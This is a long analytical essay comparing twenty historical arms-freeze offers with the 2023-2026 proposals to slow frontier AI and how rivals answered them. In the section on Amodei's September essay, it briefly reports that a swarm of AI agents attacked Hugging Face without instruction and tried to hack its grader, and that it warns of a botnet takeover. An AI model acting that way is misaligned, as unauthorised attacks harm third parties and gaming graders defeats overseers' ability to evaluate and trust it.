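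Publicity was one aim of Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium, as the Americans said. But the moratorium lasted more than eighteen months and set back Soviet weapons work, which Khrushchev's 1958 halt had hardly done.

### Reykjavik

Gorbachev met Reagan in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986 and offered to cut long-range nuclear weapons by half and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would keep to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory. Gorbachev said that the Soviets "were not trying to bury SDI", according to the American record, which the Margaret Thatcher Foundation reproduces.

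The laboratory limit would have constrained the American programme much more than the Soviet one. According to the Soviet papers, the Soviet Union was about level with the United States in ground-based defences but four to five years behind in research on space-based ones. The Americans planned to demonstrate prototypes in space by 1990. In the same period the Soviets planned only exploratory research on space-based missile defence, so they would have given up little. The treaty already allowed the new defence system they were building around Moscow.

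The Soviet Union did have one project to lose, a spacecraft that, according to Podvig, its engineers were preparing for launch in 1987 with a radar and a low-power laser to practise tracking targets for a future space weapon. In February 1987 officials cancelled those experiments, apparently because the tests would have undermined Gorbachev's position in the talks. The spacecraft flew in May without them and failed to reach orbit.

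Reagan refused to limit SDI, which he saw as insurance against a madman with a missile. He compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. He offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that, in the Russian transcript, Reagan said at the end that Gorbachev had not wanted an agreement anyway. Reagan was almost certainly wrong, since on 30 October the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, discussed a new position that would allow tests in the air and at ranges on the ground, but not in space.

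### Cost, fear and belief

Gorbachev was worried about the cost of the arms race before the summit. He told the Politburo that it was "already at the limit of our possibilities" and that the Soviet Union would lose another round. Many American accounts attribute this pressure to SDI. Podvig disagrees, because most of the Soviet programmes described as responses to SDI predated it, and few went beyond paper studies. By 1987 the Soviets had also settled on cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys and faster-burning rockets. The total military burden was heavy, but SDI probably added little to it.

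The role of fear in these offers is harder to judge. Gorbachev described the Pershing II as "a gun pressed to our temple" because it could reach Soviet territory within minutes. American specialists thought it lacked the range and accuracy for a surprise attack on the Soviet leadership, but the Soviets did not believe them. Gorbachev also worried about an attack from space, although his own scientists had told him that SDI would be easy to counter.

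Gorbachev believed in disarmament, but some of the people who wrote his proposals did not. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, explain that the Soviet General Staff drafted the plan. The drafters thought the Americans were very unlikely to accept, and that if they did, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev thought Reagan might agree. Many American officials treated the plan as propaganda, but Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down".

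### The treaty of 1987

After Reykjavik, Gorbachev still refused to agree to a deal on intermediate-range missiles without limits on SDI. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev had to sign a separate treaty on those missiles soon if he wanted one on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office. The Politburo agreed the next day. By then Gorbachev was also less afraid of SDI, partly because Soviet scientists had persuaded him that it would not work.

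Gorbachev gave way on inspection too. In March the Soviets proposed inspections at any time and place, which was more than the Americans were willing to accept. In April Gorbachev agreed to include the Oka, a new missile that the Soviets had tested only to 400 kilometres, although the treaty was to cover ranges from 500 kilometres. He kept Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of that part of the meeting. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. The military was not quite candid in its complaint, since a Soviet document from October gives the Oka's real range as up to 600 kilometres and advises against telling the Americans.

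Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It required the two countries to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In Europe the result was essentially the zero option, and the Soviet Union gave up the lead that Brezhnev had tried to freeze.

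Supporters of the NATO deployment can point out that it gave the Americans something to trade. The Soviet officers who backed the treaty did so mainly because it removed the Pershing II, which Reagan could not have offered to scrap in 1982. But the deployment alone did not change Soviet terms. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived in 1983, and Podvig finds no significant change in their position when they returned in 1985. The concessions came after Gorbachev had replaced the men who chose the SS-20 and had stopped insisting on equal cuts. Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister throughout the SS-20 deployment, was still in the Politburo in October 1986, when he called that deployment "a major error in our European policy", according to extracts from its minutes that National Review reprinted from *Der Spiegel*.

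## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

When Brezhnev offered to freeze the SS-20s, the Soviet Union was ahead in that weapon, but its lead was about to shrink. The United States was in a similar position with the atomic bomb when Baruch presented his plan in 1946, and so was the Soviet Union with anti-satellite weapons under Andropov in 1983. Being behind may therefore not be what freeze proposers have in common.

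The table compares 20 offers. "Ahead or behind" describes the proposer's position in the main weapon each offer covered. "Trend" is what would probably have happened without an agreement, based on the proposer's own forecast where one survives. Johnson's renewed offer of 1966 and Gorbachev's missile halt of April 1985 count as repeats. The table omits the Argentine-Chilean agreement of 1902 because Britain mediated it and neither side clearly proposed it.

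| Offer | Ahead or behind | Trend | Money strain | Scope | Rival's reading | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1898–99 | Behind in guns | Losing | Yes | Troops, budgets, new weapons | Russia is short of money | Refused |
| Britain, 1906–07 | Ahead | Losing | Yes | Naval budgets | Locks in British lead | Refused |
| Britain (Haldane), 1912 | Ahead | Losing | Yes | New German navy bill | Aimed at the German fleet | Failed |
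| Britain (naval holiday), 1912–13 | Ahead | Gaining | Yes | A year's new capital ships | Locks in British lead | Refused |
| United States, 1921 | Mixed | Unclear | Yes | Capital ships | Unfair but affordable | Treaty, 1922 |
| Soviet Union, 1927–28 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | All armed forces | Propaganda | Refused |
| United States (Baruch), 1946 | Ahead | Losing | Little | All dangerous atomic work | Keeps American monopoly | Vetoed |
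| Soviet Union (Gromyko), 1946 | Behind | Gaining | Unclear | Atomic bombs | A promise nobody can check | Refused |
| Soviet Union, March 1958 | Behind | Gaining | Unclear | Nuclear tests | Timed to suit Moscow | Joint halt that autumn |
| United States, August 1958 | Ahead | Losing | Little | Nuclear tests | Unclear | Halt to 1961, partial ban 1963 |
| United States, 1964 | Ahead | Unclear | Some | Missiles, bombers, defences | Keeps American superiority | Refused |
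| United States (MIRVs), 1970 | Ahead | Gaining | Some | Tests and deployment | Inspectors unacceptable | Refused |
| Soviet Union (MIRVs), 1970 | Behind | Losing | Unclear | Production and deployment | Impossible to verify | Refused |
| United States (missile defences), 1970 | Mixed | Losing | Yes | Number of sites | Acceptable at once | Treaty, 1972 |
| United States (launchers), 1970–72 | Behind | Losing | Yes | Silos and submarine tubes | Defences should come first | Five-year freeze, 1972 |
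| Soviet Union (SS-20s), 1979–82 | Ahead | Losing | Growing | Missiles in Europe | Legitimises Soviet lead | Refused |
| United States (zero option), 1981 | Behind | Gaining | Little | Intermediate-range missiles | Ignores British and French missiles | Refused, then similar terms in 1987 |
| Soviet Union (anti-satellite), 1983 | Ahead | Losing | Growing | Tests, then existing systems | Impossible to verify | No treaty |
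| Soviet Union (nuclear tests), 1985 | About level | Unclear | Yes | All nuclear tests | Propaganda | Refused |
| Soviet Union (space defences), 1986 | Behind | Losing | Yes | Work outside the laboratory | No real wish to agree | Refused |

### Three rules

Trailing powers made seven of these offers and leading powers made nine. The other four fit neither label. In 1921, for example, the United States had fewer capital ships afloat than Britain but more under construction. So it is not generally true that freezes are proposed by trailing powers. The claim fits the Soviet Union better, which was behind in four of its offers and ahead in two. Other states were behind in three and ahead in seven. After 1945, the offers Western officials received were mostly Soviet, so they had some reason to associate freezes with states that were behind.

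Three trailing powers that intended to build more weapons also made no offer when they had the chance. Germany did not propose a naval freeze to Britain before 1914, the Soviet Union made no counter-offer in 1964, and Russia kept arms limits off the agenda in 1906.

The rule that powers propose freezes when they are losing ground fits better. It holds for eleven offers, fails for five, and is unclear for four. It also helps explain why leading powers proposed freezes, because six of the nine were losing ground. But a coin tossed 16 times lands heads at least 11 times in about one try in ten, so the result could easily be luck.

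The five cases that do not fit the rule are Churchill's naval holiday, Gromyko's draft, the Soviet test halt of 1958, the American MIRV proposal and Reagan's zero option. In four of them the proposer had good reason to expect a refusal, and in the other the Soviet Union gave up little because it had just finished a test series. But the Americans were just as likely to refuse Brezhnev's 1982 offer, which does fit the rule, so an expected refusal is not enough reason to dismiss the exceptions as insincere.

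The third rule is that powers propose limits whose scope spares their own strength. An offer fits if the proposer would have given up less than its rival under its terms. Fifteen offers fit and two do not. The exceptions are Churchill's holiday, under which Britain would have given up five ships and Germany three, and Hughes's offer to scrap more tonnage than he asked of any other country. Litvinov's plan, Andropov's halt and Gorbachev's test moratorium are unclear. Andropov, for instance, stopped testing a weapon that already worked, but his draft treaty would have required the Soviet Union to destroy it.

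The rule's high score is less impressive than it looks, because governments rarely make offers that would hurt them more than their rivals, and critics can usually find some measure by which the proposer comes out ahead. Captain Müller did this with the naval holiday by pointing to the battleships that British colonies might pay for. The rule helps interpret an offer once it is made, but it does not predict who will make one.

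Financial strain predicts a little more. The proposer was clearly under such strain in nine of the 20 offers, if a Congress unwilling to pay counts. Three of those nine proposers were ahead, three behind and three level or mixed, so the wish to save money seems to have little to do with whether a state was ahead or behind.

### Signs of relief and signs of advantage

A rival that receives an offer of a freeze wants to know whether the proposer is seeking relief from the arms race or an advantage in it. Four signs could have helped rivals tell which, and some worked much better than others.

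States often proposed a halt when they had finished, or nearly finished, a programme of their own. In 1958 the Soviet Union and the United States each offered to stop nuclear testing after completing a series of tests. The United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, when its own build-up was nearly over, and the Soviet Union declared an anti-satellite moratorium in 1983, when its weapon was already in service. Such timing was a poor guide to whether a halt would last, though it looks like bad faith. The 1958 halt lasted almost three years, and the Soviet Union was still keeping its anti-satellite moratorium in the late 1980s, after the Americans had overtaken it. Ministers may find it easier to persuade their generals to stop when a programme is complete. An offer that interrupts a programme is better evidence of sincerity, as when Hughes offered to scrap ships that were more than half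 built.

Identical terms were the least reliable sign that a proposal was fair. The 1964 freeze applied the same rule to both countries but would have stopped far more Soviet missiles than American ones. The 1922 and 1972 treaties set openly unequal limits, and governments still signed them. Comparing what each side would have built without the agreement is a better test, but it depends on forecasts that the two sides usually dispute.

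A state that accepts inspectors seems to have nothing to hide, but a closed society gives up more by accepting them than an open one does. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse and look worse. A senior American involved in the 1964 freeze said that mutual inspection of missile stocks was really no more acceptable to Washington than to Moscow.

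Refusing inspection was not good evidence of cheating. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspection because it would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because they might help his enemies overthrow him, and by 1996 he had suspended the weapons programmes they were looking for. When Averell Harriman, an American envoy, promised Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev answered that a mouse in a room with cheese will always go for the cheese. Fearon (1998) quotes the exchange in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*.

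Inspection was a good sign only when the more secretive state accepted it. Gorbachev accepted it from 1985 and went further than the Americans wanted. By 1987 American officials were calling their own demand for inspection anywhere, at any time, the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it could have let Soviet inspectors visit a Kellogg's cereal factory.

An offer to give up existing forces was the most reliable sign that a proposal was serious, provided the proposer named the forces and would give them up early. Hughes listed the ships the United States would scrap, Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, and both got treaties. Distant or general promises meant much less. Litvinov offered to abolish every army, and the Soviet generals who drafted the 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons expected the Americans to reject it. Even a real sacrifice did not prove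 a generous motive, since Congress might never have funded some of the ships Hughes gave up.

### Why states sign unequal terms

Most offers suited the proposer, so the rival's willingness to sign any of them needs explaining. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three aims: disarmament, which weakens the groups that profit from war; stability, which limits the weapons that reward striking first; and advantage, which keeps the more dangerous state weaker. Maurer then gives four ways in which a state might accept a deal that favours its rival:

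- the rival tricks it;
- its leader is politically weak and needs the credit for an agreement;
- each side gains a different advantage;
- the two sides make different forecasts.

The last two explanations fit the signed agreements best. In 1922 Japan accepted fewer battleships in return for limits on fortifying Pacific bases, and in 1972 the Soviet Union was allowed more missile launchers while the United States kept its lead in warheads. Some observers attribute Gorbachev's concessions to political weakness. None of the treaties was clearly the result of a trick, although American officials often feared one.

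In a later book Maurer argues that Nixon, Kissinger and Laird used the missile talks to steer competition towards areas of American strength. Kissinger told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve equality at worst and "a U.S. edge at best". Maurer's argument explains the third rule well, but his evidence is mainly American, and he says the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

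### What rivals can see

The naval powers limited battleships but not aircraft, and Robert Kaufman's 1990 book on arms control before nuclear weapons helps explain why. Coe and Vaynman quote his finding that American officials thought a capital ship "easy to count and difficult to hide". The same officials ruled out limits on military aircraft because they could not draw a clear line between the military and civilian aircraft industries. They also feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

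Coe and Vaynman build this into a general theory. One state may arm in secret and another watches it. An agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Their condition is roughly

$$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda G - k$$

τ is the chance of catching a cheat, and λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheat gains if its arming succeeds, k is the cost of trying, and δ is a discount factor below 1. If S is 10, G is 30, λ is 0.2, k is 1 and δ is close to 1, the watcher needs at least a 37.5 per cent chance of catching a cheat.

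But inspectors also see things that would help their side in a war. If the inspecting side would be tempted to attack or build once inspections could catch 30 per cent of cheats, no level of inspection would make an agreement possible. If the temptation began only at 60 per cent, any detection rate from 37.5 to 60 per cent would work. If spies and satellites could catch 40 per cent on their own, the two sides would not need inspectors.

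The theory explains the scope of the 1922 treaty and the inspection rules of 1987. For the 1987 inspections, American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile factory. It measured the second stage of each missile that left, so inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 without opening the canister.

The theory is less convincing about 1964. Coe and Vaynman argue that the freeze failed and the 1972 limits succeeded because satellites had improved in between. In their appendix, they date the later agreement to 1979, which makes the gap fifteen years instead of eight, and they mention only in a footnote that the freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. That was reason enough to refuse, however good the satellites were. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be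 open to a deal before they can usefully discuss how to enforce it.

### Bargaining while power shifts

Fearon argued in 1998 that states usually have many agreements to choose from and must settle on one before they can enforce it. If they expect it to last, they have more reason to hold out for better terms. John Foster Dulles reasoned this way in June 1955, when he wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, which gave the United States a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished".

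Dulles was probably right that military spending was straining the Soviet Union but wrong about how soon that strain would lead to concessions. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA put Soviet military spending at 11 to 13 per cent of national output in 1978, and independent scholars put it at 15 to 17 per cent in the late 1980s. The major Soviet concessions came more than thirty years after he wrote.

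If Fearon is right, governments should find short freezes easier to accept than long ones, and the record partly supports this. Governments accepted a one-year test halt in 1958 and a five-year freeze on launchers in 1972, while both permanent plans of 1946 failed. But Germany refused a one-year naval holiday, and the missile defence treaty of 1972 had no time limit.

Elsewhere Fearon considers bargains over things that affect future bargaining power, such as territory that helps a state grow stronger and demand more. Powell (2006) finds the same problem behind preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. An arms freeze raises a similar difficulty. A declining state wants to stop its rival early because the rival cannot reliably promise not to use its future strength. The rising state prefers to keep building because it cannot rely on a promise of better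 terms later. This fits the finding that powers losing ground make more of the offers.

In a draft paper, *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), Fearon models two states that add to their arsenals and can attack at any time. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many weapons as the defender to win. If each state has two weapons, either can secretly build a third and attack successfully. If each has three, a fourth gives a ratio of only 1.33, so the race can safely stop. Fearon does not apply the model to treaties, but it suggests that a freeze at a high level may be safer than one near zero. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban. This may be one reason the superpowers could freeze thousands of launchers in 1972 but could not agree to abolish a handful of bombs in 1946.

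### Gray's objection

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails when states need it most, because they can agree on limits only when they are friendly enough to have little need for them. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) cites Gray and argues that hostile states are unlikely to limit weapons they consider critical to their aims. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) reuses Gray's subtitle as its title and warns against expecting limits to solve the problem of deterring Russia and China together.

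Gray's claim is too strong. The superpowers stopped nuclear testing in 1958, and they signed the 1963 treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A War on the Rocks analysis of a wider range of cases also finds that rivals have reached agreements in both tense and calm periods.

But Gray was closer to the truth about what such agreements contain. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and the 1972 freeze allowed both sides to add warheads. Best observes that states have universally banned only the weapons that major powers persuaded themselves they could do without. The 1987 treaty is the strongest counterexample, since the Soviet Union gave up a type of weapon in which it led.

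Gray would probably have answered that Soviet aims had changed by then. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, partly supports that answer. It argues that changes of leader and social unrest can make agreement possible. Andropov and Gorbachev both announced their halts within a year of taking over, which fits her argument, though Gorbachev took two more years to reach a treaty.

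### Weaknesses of the comparison

The twenty offers in the table come from perhaps seven separate contests. Three came from one British government competing with the German fleet, and four of the American and Soviet offers came from a single set of missile talks. Because offers from the same contest are not independent, the score for powers losing ground is even weaker evidence than the coin-toss comparison suggests.

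The Soviet Union and the United States made eight of the 20 offers each, so the table mainly describes the Cold War. Leaving out the Soviet offers changes the second rule's score from eleven fits and five misfits to seven and three, which is about the same proportion. Historians can read what American officials told each other before most of the American offers, but they often have to judge Soviet motives from speeches. This probably makes the Soviet offers look more like propaganda than they were.

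Offers that nobody recorded, or that nobody made, are a harder problem. Historians know about Kuropatkin's plan for a pact with Austria because Witte talked and the papers survived, but other ministries must have dropped similar plans without leaving a record. Fearon points out that studying only negotiations misses the cases in which both sides thought any deal unenforceable and never started talking. He suggests choosing issues instead of negotiations, then asking whether leaders believed they were missing a good agreement. Scholars' choice of cases can also introduce bias. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, which compares ways of slowing a race, takes its examples only from races that did not end in war, and so leaves out the Anglo-German one.

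Finally, it is easy to judge in hindsight who was losing ground. McNamara did not expect the Soviet Union to catch up after 1964, but it did. The 1964 freeze fits the second rule if judged by the actual result, but not if judged by McNamara's forecast. The naval holiday also fits if Müller was right that Britain could not keep up its shipbuilding. The second rule's score therefore ranges from 11 to 13 out of 17, depending on how these two cases are judged.

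## Who has asked for an AI slowdown, and how rivals replied, 2023 to 2026

Governments made all 20 offers in the comparison, but calls to slow AI have come mostly from company heads, employees and campaigners, who cannot bind a foreign state and often cannot bind each other. By 2026 several leading companies had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, but the American and Chinese governments had not.

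### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available model, about a week earlier. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They feared AI-written propaganda, mass automation of jobs and a loss of human control. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk.

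Critics suspected that Musk wanted time to catch up. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. Earlier that March, he had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada, and he announced it in July.

The pause would have suited him because a company with no model, or one weaker than GPT-4, could have kept training until it reached GPT-4's level while OpenAI waited. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed too, and his company was also well behind OpenAI in language models.

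However, Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014. Later in 2023 he said he had not expected anyone to agree to a pause and had wanted to put his opinion on record, so his signature looks more like a gesture than a plan to gain six months. The suspicion is also less plausible for the academics Bengio and Russell, who had no company that stood to catch up.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. None of the leading laboratories stopped training. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention the pace of development, so they could sign it without changing their work.

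In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe.

### Anthropic before its call

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, would make the most detailed proposal for a slowdown in 2026, but at the start of that year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that one was impossible. He told an audience at Davos on 20 January that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, spoke on the same panel. He thought that society would need AI to develop more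 slowly to absorb it well, but that this "would require some coordination".

In a May paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. To do so, they would have to stop the evasion of American export controls on advanced chips and stop distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Trailing powers complain that leaders want to lock in their advantage, and few leading powers have stated that aim so openly.

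In June two Anthropic executives, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, warned about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, reports that the company also made a first pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. A leading company risks little with such a pledge, because it isn't bound if any rival refuses.

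In July, industry employees published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. "Pacing" soon became the usual word for slowing frontier AI without stopping it. Amodei linked to the letter when he set out his own plan two months later.

That same month, he was pressing for measures that would slow only China. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* describes his proposals to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese AI companies and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He said China could not build stronger models than the United States without American chips, but could use distillation to get within a few months of the American frontier. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation.

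### The essay of 12 September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack that target, and they also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

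He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this might break competition law, so they would need help from their governments.
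3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the third step had four levels. They rose from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement just below the pause.

Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, so he was not asking for a freeze or a moratorium, at least at first. He left open how much slower the companies should go. He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made "little sense", because the models of that time could not act as agents or deceive anyone very well. Using them to study alignment, or how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, was like studying human psychology with bacteria. He believed an extra year or two would be far more useful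 now.

His argument about 2023 is only partly convincing. Researchers had less to learn from GPT-4 than from the models of 2026, but a six-month pause might still have helped governments and evaluators prepare. He was also defending a choice Anthropic made at the time.

### How much slowing the lead allows

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a reply to Amodei's essay, the main condition on China in his plan was that companies in democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects linked to the Communist Party. A longer delay would let those projects pull ahead, and Amodei feared that China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

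If American companies were nine months ahead and Chinese companies advanced at a steady speed, the Americans could delay their work by up to nine months in total without falling behind. A six-week delay would cut the lead to seven and a half months. If the Chinese companies were gaining three months every year, the lead would disappear in three years even if the Americans never slowed.

This explains why Amodei's plan for slowing down also asked Washington to tighten controls on China by withholding advanced chips, stopping smuggling and preventing distillation. He wanted the American lead to be "as large as possible", and Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, quotes his forecast that these measures would slow China enough to widen it significantly over three to five years.

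The New Indian Express article says he never resolved the tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two demands conflict if the controls fail, but working controls would make them consistent by giving the companies the spare time they need. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes one gap that would be hard to close: Chinese companies can remotely rent America's best chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

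The same Indian article draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. According to the article, this outcome disappears when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting the laggard's chip supply does not have the same effect. Amodei wrote three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, he emphasized the wrong measure. Restricting chips could still gain time in practice, though a model with four variables can't show how much.

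### The other companies

On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, published a new version of its index, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points. Amodei proposed a slowdown five days later, while Anthropic was tied for the lead.

Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", that OpenAI would also let in evaluators, and that pacing had been a primary subject of discussion inside the company for weeks. Musk, whose company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, was behind the two leaders, replied "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Hassabis among the supporters.

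Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model without one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

In these replies, the companies committed to little beyond the evaluators. The Insider, a Russian news site relaying *The Washington Post*, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to work together on restraining the pace of AI development, which goes further than their public statements. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

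Musk then narrowed his support. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such a limit would hurt the leaders most, because they have the strongest products to withhold, while a company in Musk's position could keep catching up in private. It also would not address Amodei's main concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

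Several critics thought Amodei wanted to protect his company's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was willing to accept that the concern was genuine, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Alberto reported reactions ranging from suspicion of a marketing ploy before the share sale to complaints that pacing was nowhere near enough. He thought other companies would struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI in any case.

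One weakness of the marketing theory is that investors normally pay for growth, so a promise to grow more slowly is an odd way to attract them. The theory that Amodei wanted to preserve a lead is harder to dismiss, because a slowdown that bound all American laboratories equally would tend to keep them in their existing order, and Anthropic was at or near the top. But his first step, the only one he took alone, let outsiders see into his company and required nothing of its rivals.

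### Washington

President Trump rejected the idea within days. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him, via Reuters, as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, and he called fears about AI a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said on 15 September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted laboratories to be held accountable for what they built, but he also put staying ahead of China first.

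These are lost-advantage objections from the leading power's government. In his essay, Amodei cited Bessent and accepted the main premise, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The two men disagreed about whether the American lead was large enough to give up some of it for safety.

Trump, who refused to slow American companies, was also less strict with China than Amodei wanted. NDTV reports that he kept controls on the most advanced chips but was willing to sell China a less advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, which Beijing had avoided in order to build up its own industry. His administration had held back from harsher action against smuggling and distillation, partly because of China's hold over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

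### Beijing

Chinese officials and newspapers attacked the essay almost at once. On 13 September the *Global Times*, a state-owned tabloid, accused Amodei of proposing a quiet AI cold war that would widen the American lead through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

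The state newspaper *China Daily* described statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* also quotes the newspaper's comparison with a club whose members write the rules before announcing the guest list. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article that weekend about countries that use their advantages in AI to restrict others' access to technology in the name of national security.

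The *Global Times* then collected expert opinions in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, argued that a leader who finds it "harder to stay ahead" wants everyone else to slow down. He expected no American company to really slow down. Ma was describing a leading power that is losing ground, and Anthropic's own complaints in July support his view that the lead is shrinking.

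The Chinese criticism was strongest on the chip controls. Amodei had written openly that he wanted the American lead to grow, and some analysts already regarded the controls as pacing that Washington imposed on China alone, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The criticism was weaker on the slowdown itself. China would gain if only American companies slowed down, so Beijing had no obvious reason to resent the first two steps.

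### The engineers' objection

Chinese engineers made the lock-in objection in more personal terms. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen models, wrote that only those who already have resources can withstand a pause, not those who are still building. He said a general pause threatened to "close the frontier" to rising companies before they could compete.

Exame reports his post as part of the reaction to the American executives, but he wrote it on 11 September, the day before Amodei published. He must have been answering the wider debate, which had intensified that week after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

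Lin Junyang, who formerly led research on Qwen, complained that Americans were telling Chinese developers to slow down just as they tried to accelerate. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why the same people always had the right to define the game and change its rules.

The strength of this objection depends on the scope of the slowdown. Under the 2023 letter, a laboratory below the level of GPT-4 could have kept working. Amodei's first two steps applied to frontier companies in democratic countries, so they would not have stopped Alibaba or MiniMax either. A full pause, the last of his four levels, probably would have stopped them. Zhang's phrase about a general pause accurately describes that case, and his employer was catching up.

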